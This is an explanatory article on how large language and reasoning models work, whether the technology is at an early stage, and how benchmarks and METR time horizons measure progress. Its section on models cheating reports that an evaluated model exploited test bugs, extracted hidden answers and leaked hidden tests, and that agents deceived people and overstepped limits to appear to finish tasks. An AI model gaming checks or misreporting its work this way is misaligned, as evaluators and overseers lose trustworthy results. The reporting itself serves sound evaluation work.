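# How advanced are large language models and reasoning models, and is the technology still at an early stage?

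## What are large language models and reasoning models?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People use them to answer questions, translate, and write documents and computer code, and many models now accept images and sound as well as text. A reasoning model is a language model with further training that leads it to write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. The leading models of 2026 are all reasoning models.

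The idea of predicting text piece by piece is much older than the computers that made it practical. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a hidden text letter by letter, correcting them after each mistake, to measure how much information English text carries. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe training a language model as the same guessing game in their widely used university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The model predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time.

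### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of one. A common English word is usually one token. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces because so much of the training text is English. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 12-word German title, from a paper by Einstein, which becomes 27 tokens. Each token has an index number, which the network replaces with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Training adjusts these vectors so that tokens with similar meanings end up with similar vectors.

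The vectors then pass through the many layers of a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models. In each layer, the transformer's central operation, attention, updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions. The content of the text determines how much each earlier position contributes. Researchers who looked inside trained models found some attention units that connect a direct object to its verb, and others that connect "her" to an earlier "she", links the models learned in training without anyone programming them.

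A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that govern this arithmetic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. According to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* page, one version of Google's Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time.

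After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words.

| Possible next word | Score | Probability | Loss if this word is correct |
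|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The last column is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each position in the training text, the correct next token is already known, because it is simply the next token in the document. The loss at that position is

loss = −log p(correct token),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (the table uses natural logarithms). A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If the next word was "that", to which the model gave only 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The training program averages the loss over a batch of tokens and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Doubling the probability of "that" to 0.16 would cut the loss on that token by 0.69.

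To write text, the program running the model picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the network again. It repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the response. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 in the example above raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

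Learning to predict text teaches a model more than how to write fluently, because good prediction often depends on knowledge. A model that regularly completes "The square root of 4 is" correctly has learned some arithmetic, and one that completes "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has learned some literary history. Models also absorb prejudices in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example that if "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough in the training text, a model can learn to associate professors only with men.

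### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict tokens in a large body of text. Most of the text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes snapshots of billions of pages. Developers add more carefully chosen material, such as books and Wikipedia, and filter out duplicates, toxic content, and boilerplate such as menus.

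The result, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could be part of a list of exercises, but it does not answer the user's request.

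Instruction tuning deals with this problem. Developers assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response, and continue training the model with the same loss as before, computed only on the response tokens. The specific choice of tasks seems to matter little, because the model learns to follow instructions in general.

Training on human preferences comes next. People (or another model) compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. An algorithm then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. This gives the model examples of what to avoid, which instruction tuning mostly lacks. The preferred response can still be bad. In one published dataset, the preferred response to a prompt asking whether ketchup counts as a smoothie claims that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies. The method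 still seems to work as long as the preferred responses are better than the rejected ones.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Here the score is a verifiable reward, meaning one that a program can compute, for example by testing whether code works. One school-level problem asks how many cups of seed a man needs to feed the birds a cup a day from December to February, and the program only has to check that the final answer is 90. This stage produces reasoning models, usually after some training on worked examples. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination as the dominant recipe since the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated it.

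This account relies mainly on open models and published research, since companies reveal few details about how they train closed models. Its outline fits what they do disclose. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend).

Ordinary use does not change a model's parameters. If a user puts a few examples of a new task into the prompt, the model will often pick up the pattern, an effect known as in-context learning. But what it picks up exists only in the text of that conversation and does not carry over to the next one.

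### How reasoning models answer, and what makes an agent

A reasoning model produces tokens one at a time like any other language model, but it writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it answers. In that working it can break the problem into parts, try an approach, notice an error and start again. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier ones. This approach began as a prompting technique. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers found in 2022 that models often did better at arithmetic and logic when the prompt told them to think step by step. Reasoning models do this without being told. Some products show the working to the user, while others hide it or show a summary. Even visible working may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, according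 to Aalto University's *Recent Trends* course page.

The extra steps take time and money because they add to inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, which grows with the number of tokens the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, developers pay $40 per million tokens that the model writes, so a response of 10,000 tokens, perhaps mostly reasoning, costs 40 cents. Any discussion of where AI progress comes from should distinguish inference compute from training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability, and it rises as methods and data improve.

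An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that acts over many steps to complete a task. The model still only produces tokens, but some of those tokens specify an action, such as a search with a particular query. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the loop with an early design called ReAct. The model is asked what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally made for. It first writes that it should look up the remote, then searches for it. The result mentions a media program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no such page but returns a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that title, finds that keyboard function keys also control the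 program, and answers with that.

Agents in 2026 run the same kind of loop with far more tools and for much longer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can use a computer for jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that each do part of the work. Tasks this long run into the limit of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The older solution was to have the model summarise its work whenever the window filled up, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep running notes and search through earlier windows.

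### The main models and who makes them

The transformer was designed for machine translation, and researchers soon found that it suited almost any task involving text. Before GPT-2, the usual way to solve a language problem was to collect labelled examples and train a separate system for it. With a sufficiently good next-word predictor, people could instead type in a question and let the model complete the answer.

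| Date | Model or design | Maker | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer | Google researchers | The network design that nearly all later models use |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Prompting as a substitute for task-specific training |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | A much larger model, with 175 billion parameters, that could pick up tasks from a few examples |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | A free chat program that brought language models to the general public |
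| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | A more capable successor that could also take images as input |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | The company's first reasoning model |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | A reasoning model that anyone could download, with a report on its training |
| September–November 2026 | Gemini 4 | Google | The company's current family of frontier models |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | The company's most capable generally available model for technical work |
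| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | The company's current model for demanding professional work |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, make the leading models of late 2026. They now release new versions within weeks of one another. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A second, Carbon, became generally available on 10 November, and a cheaper one, Neon, followed on 18 November, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before Neon, along with Sol, a less expensive model for everyday work, Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

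Companies do not always make everything they have available to the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, has advanced cybersecurity abilities that security teams can use if they apply and pass a verification process. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models to guard against misuse.

All of these are closed models, which customers use through an app or a programming interface without receiving the parameters. Makers of open-weight models, such as Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek's models, publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. According to Aalto University, the reported results for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, were competitive with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 followed a month later, only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and its reported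 performance was comparable to o1's on selected tests of mathematics and coding. Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of tests and model versions. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they remain some months behind the best closed ones.

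## What would it mean for the technology to be at an early stage?

People who disagree about whether language models are an early technology often mean different things by "early." They may mean that the models will still improve a lot, or that engineers have not yet agreed on how to build them. They may also mean that the models fail too often for people to rely on them, that their makers do not understand them well, or that few people have made them part of their work. A technology can be early in one of these respects and late in another. For example, aspirin went on sale in 1899, and people in much of the world had been taking it for decades before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

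The table gives the kind of evidence that would point each way on the five questions.

| Question | Evidence of an early stage | Evidence of a late stage |
|---|---|---|
| How much improvement is left? | Ability rises as fast as before, and no limit is in sight | Each further gain takes more effort than the last |
| Has the basic design settled? | Rival designs compete, and major changes are frequent | Nearly all makers use one design and compete on cost |
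| Is the product dependable? | Users have to check the results, and failures come as a surprise | Failures are rare and mostly predictable |
| Do its makers understand it? | They learn what a new version can do by trying it out | They can predict what it will do and explain why it fails |
| How far has it spread? | Most users have not changed how they work | Most possible users rely on it, and the gains show in economic statistics |

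### The S-curve, and why it hides the ceiling

People usually picture a technology running out of improvement as an S-curve, which the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster popularized in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. The curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into improving it. At first, people experiment and often fail, so a lot of effort brings little progress. Progress speeds up once they learn what works, then slows as the technology nears some limit. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of sailing ships, which were limited by the power of the wind. Each limit applies to a particular design, and shipbuilders made faster ships by switching to steam, which had its own curve.

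A simple version of the curve is

x = E/(1 + E/K),

where x is performance, K is the ceiling, and E is the performance the technology would reach if it had no ceiling. Suppose that E grows exponentially. While E is small compared with K, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, and x is almost the same as E. When E equals K, x is half of K. After that x levels off and creeps towards K without reaching it. Here are two technologies that start out alike, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

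| E | x if the ceiling is 100 | x if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

At E = 10 the second technology is only 9% ahead, a gap that measurement error could easily hide, so early data cannot reveal the ceiling. At E = 100 the first has used up half of its room for improvement and the second less than a tenth. If E doubles every year, going from 10 to 100 takes about three years and four months, so the two technologies look much the same until shortly before one of them stalls. At that rate, a ceiling ten times as high delays the halfway point by only the same three years and four months.

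The growth rate gives a slightly earlier warning. The percentage growth of x equals the percentage growth of E multiplied by (1 − x/K). At E = 10, growth has slowed by 9% for the technology with the low ceiling and by 1% for the one with the high ceiling. If the curve really has this shape, a slowdown of less than 10% means that the ceiling is at least ten times the current level.

Even this is hard to do for language models, because ability has no natural unit and nobody can say what "ten times as capable" would mean. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) have a maximum score of 100%, so scores eventually flatten even if the models keep improving. Companies are also putting much more money into AI each year, so ability could rise steadily over time while each dollar buys less of it. The MIT lecturer recommends using the S-curve to raise questions, such as which performance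 measure to plot, and warns that it is "not a magic forecasting tool".

Improving models by scaling, which means using ever more data and computing power, does seem to be getting harder. Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the latest panel credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, but finds that data and computing power are both running short. The panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and inference compute, and expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the pace holds. In Foster's terms, the curve for scaling may be flattening while the curve for reasoning and inference compute takes over.

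There was little sign of an overall slowdown that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of publicly available models at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The results are good evidence that the models had not yet reached a ceiling on the kind of work METR tests, but they cannot show how far away the ceiling is, for the reason the two curves illustrate.

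### Has the design settled?

In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback studied how innovation changes as an industry matures. They described a period of competing designs that ends when one becomes dominant, meaning that makers and customers take its main features for granted. Around 1900, for example, Americans could buy cars that ran on steam, electricity or petrol, but by the 1920s nearly all new cars had petrol engines.

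Abernathy and Utterback called the first period the fluid phase. *Dynamic Competitive Strategies* describes the products of this phase as little more than experiments in the marketplace. Producers are still learning what customers need, customers are learning what the technology can do, and firms compete mainly on features. A transitional phase follows, and then a "specific" one, in which, as Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, puts it, "technological diversity gives way to standardization". A comparison of the phases by John Bessant and Joe Tidd, which Cunningham reproduces, gives some usable tests:

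| | Fluid phase | Transitional phase | Specific phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete on | What the product can do | Variety of products | Cost |
| Typical innovation | Frequent major changes to the product | Major changes to how firms make it | Small improvements to both |
| Products on sale | Diverse, often custom-made | At least one stable or dominant design | Mostly standard and alike |

Language models fit more than one column. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design from 2017, so by that measure the technology left the fluid phase years ago. The training methods are much newer, since reasoning models date only from 2024. The products built on the models are newer still, and companies keep changing what an agent can do and how long it can work alone. The leading companies mostly compete on ability, as in the fluid phase, but Google and OpenAI also compete on price with their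 cheaper models. Overall, the network design seems to have settled, at least for now, while the methods for training and using it still seem to be changing.

A settled design can still improve a great deal, as petrol cars did for the rest of the twentieth century. It can also stop being settled. According to *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, radical innovations often happen when people add entirely new requirements to a previously stable list. Acting in the physical world might be one such requirement for AI, which is part of the case for other kinds of AI.

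### Dependability and understanding

The S-curve and the dominant design both come from studies of physical products, and neither deals with how often a product fails. This omission matters because a model can be much less reliable in everyday use than its best work suggests. A model that does a job correctly nine times in ten might be very useful to someone who checks the results but useless to someone who wants to stop checking.

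The technology writer Michael Parekh described this kind of "early" in *AI: Compaction is the New 640K* (Parekh, 20 September 2026). After a small failure in one of Anthropic's most expensive products, he wrote that frontier AI was barely on the first rung of a ladder that the personal computer took 45 years to climb. The title compares compaction, the summarising that some products still do when a context window fills up, to the notorious 640-kilobyte memory limit on early PCs. One user's bad experience is weak evidence of how common such failures are. The comparison is still useful because it is about whether a product works smoothly for its user, and a model can fall short there while doing very well on difficult problems.

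In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a related argument about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, he finds, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than the tests. Such a gap is compatible with fast progress, and Naam calls the models' abilities impressive. He argues mainly against treating a benchmark trend as a forecast of what AI will soon do unsupervised.

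Engineers can make a product reliable by trial and error without knowing why it works, so understanding is a separate measure of maturity from reliability. The makers of language models know every step of the arithmetic, since they wrote the programs that carry it out. At a late stage, they would also be able to predict what a new model can do and trace a particular mistake to its cause. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the university's annual report on AI, finds that AI's capabilities are advancing quickly, while people's ability to measure and manage them is advancing more slowly. Kinniment and colleagues also report that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure. This difficulty is only limited evidence of poor understanding, because one ordinary reason a test stops working is that models have become too good for it.

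### How far a general-purpose technology has spread

Economists call technologies such as the steam engine and the electric motor, which changed many industries at once, general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines them by three properties. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it. It has a lot of potential for technical improvement. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that when it improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive. Inventions in those industries then make it more worthwhile to improve the original technology.

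Because of the third property, such a technology can still be early in its spread long after people have started buying it. Most of the benefit depends on things that users still have to invent. Factory owners, for instance, had to rearrange their buildings to get the most out of electric motors. If language models are a general-purpose technology, the number of people who have tried one is a poor measure of the technology's stage. Better evidence would be how many organisations have redesigned a job around the models, and whether doing so has raised output or profits.

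So far, AI's effects are hard to find in economy-wide figures. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the AI100 panel's conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way", which covers both macroeconomic data and companies' returns. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives, and 56% said that AI had neither raised their revenue nor cut their costs over the previous 12 months. Only 12% said it had done both (*Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away*, Fast Company, 2026).

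One would expect low returns early in the spread of a general-purpose technology, but also from a technology that will never repay the investment. Calling the technology "early" assumes that the returns will come. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to check whether the organisations that have changed their work the most are doing better than the rest.

### What people mean when they disagree

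Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and was the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, wrote that "we're still early in the development of large language models". The line is from his undated letter *Who Will Control Cutting-Edge Language Models?*, probably written around the start of 2023, judging by the models it mentions. The letter discusses whether a handful of companies would control the best models. Ng expected training to become much easier and many companies to offer powerful models, so by "early" he meant that the technology could still improve, mainly by getting cheaper, and spread to more companies. His prediction has held up fairly well, given how close the best open-weight models have come to the leaders.

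In December 2025 Ng suggested that the year might be remembered as the dawn of the AI industrial era, according to iTiger's *Andrew Ng's Year-End Outlook* (2025). That is mostly a claim about construction and use. In March 2026 he told Fast Company that AI able to perform the full breadth of human intellectual tasks was still decades away. This only indirectly addresses how much improvement is left, because he estimated the time to a goal without saying whether language models can reach it.

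Louis Castricato appears to take the opposite side. "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research," he told the Associated Press in June 2026. "Now it's just applications." *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he left his doctorate at Brown University to found Overworld. The company builds world models, AI systems that learn how an environment behaves and responds to actions. He knows language models well, but his company stands to benefit if people believe the next big discoveries lie elsewhere.

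Taken at face value, his claim about design means that the main ideas behind language models are in place and only applications remain. This is compatible with Ng's letter, because the technology may still be very early in its spread and could keep getting cheaper and more capable for years without a new fundamental idea.

The people who do disagree with Castricato expect another change to the basic recipe for language models. They can point out that training models to reason became standard practice less than two years before he spoke. He could reply that reasoning models are still transformers that predict the next token, and that reinforcement learning is decades older than they are. The dispute is partly about what counts as a fundamental change and partly about whether researchers will find another method that improves language models as much as training them to reason did.

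## How is progress measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

To judge how much reasoning training improved models, and whether progress has slowed since, researchers mostly rely on single-benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one number, while the time horizon expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. All three measures depend on a chosen set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, so they share some weaknesses.

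### Single benchmarks

The simplest kind of benchmark is an exam scored by the percentage of right answers. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 covering subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and, in 2025, GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93% without cheating. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise. This is called saturation, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

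Raw scores also mislead because the usable range does not run from 0 to 100. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this on one test with the formula

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum − guessing score).

On MMLU, with a guessing score of 25% and a maximum of 93%, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 28% and GPT-4's 86.4% becomes 90%.

When the best models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%, according to Lee. The top score had risen to 44.7% by April 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The scores don't show how much harder this exam is than MMLU, so gains on one cannot be added to gains on the other.

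Another problem is contamination, which is when a test's questions and answers end up in the training data, so a model can score well by recalling them. One check is to compare results on public and private tasks. METR (2026) did this in March for its own tasks, about 15% of which are public. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% time horizon by 5–10%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. METR's analyst suspected that this drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate, although contamination could also produce such a drop. Nearly all of the difference came from a few problems about making code run better, which Opus 4.6 is good at in general, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks.

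Scores also depend on the test setup, which includes the tools and instructions a model gets, the number of attempts, the token limit and the software that runs the test. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models solved harder tasks when they had more tokens and more attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-4o and o3 did slightly worse on the same tasks when METR switched to different testing software. A company that tunes the setup to suit its own model may report an honest score that still isn't comparable with a competitor's.

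### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An old model and a new one often have no useful test in common, because the old one fails everything on the hard test and the new one passes everything on the easy test. Schools have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams, and statisticians developed item response theory to deal with it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the theory to AI models, treating each benchmark as one exam question that a model can get partly right. The expected score is

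p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, which is its ECI, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different discrimination:

| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
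|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty, but it saturates sooner. By the formula, models at 170 and 175 would score 99.4% and 99.8% on it, a difference too small to measure.

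Epoch starts with only the scores, and a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit them. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every gap between ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Epoch therefore has to choose a scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

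Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds a new result, so a model's ECI can change a little even when nobody has retested it. Epoch acknowledges in its *FAQ* that companies may publish only their best results, and it tries to offset this with its own tests and independent ones. It has no such remedy for companies that train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. The single number also hides jaggedness, since a model that is superb in one specialty can get a low ECI. Nor does a high ECI guarantee that a model can do a job competently. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees.

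### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from seconds to more than 20 hours of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) It uses estimates for the rest. A model running as an agent then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

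A program fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The program picks h and β separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. This is the ECI formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that METR gets the difficulty from human times.

When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

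80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply a β of about 0.81, and the curve then gives a predicted success rate for any other task length.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
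| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These are averages over many tasks. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at about a third on every attempt and failed at about a third on every attempt. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

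Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones, and doing better on easy tasks can lower it. In its March analysis, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed a few. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

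### What the time horizon leaves out

The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. In the version of the collection that METR introduced in January 2026, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes the dataset for listing the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

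The people METR timed were also new to each project. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who knew the code would often need much less time. The tasks are cleaner than most work because each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score much lower when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

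Results for software are weak evidence about other kinds of work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor perception is one reason.

Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the January collection, in which no task takes more than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the limit of its ability. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14½ hours, to 8 or 20. In June METR (2026) ran the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the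 model's ability.

Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find one willing to do it. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they need human judges, which makes scoring slower and more open to disagreement.

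The choice of tasks affects the measured rate of progress as well as individual models' results. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

### When models cheat on the test

A model can also pass a task without doing it. METR (2026) ran into this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

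| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding those attempts removes the evidence on several of the longest tasks. Any cheating that the reviewers miss raises the estimate.

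GPT-5.6 Sol was not an isolated case. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, says that agents had cheated in some of the long-task runs that had looked successful. It also says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to finish it. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever passes the check. If so, better models may be better at finding flaws in a test, and long tasks give them more chances to do so.

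### Does ability have a scale at all?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even if all the problems so far were fixed, with clean questions, accurate human times and no cheating, there would still be no good answer to whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. Such claims need a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same rise in temperature. Exam scores generally don't work this way. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. Lizka (2026) had made a similar point in February in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, arguing that slopes and turning points mean little when scores have no natural units.

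Epoch's FAQ says that a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that these equal intervals come from the choice of σ. For a given discrimination, the formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of ability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. It assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, whether the subject is chess puzzles or coding. The data do not single out that curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores about as well. Lewis argues that without the assumption that all benchmarks share one shape, the scores can only rank models.

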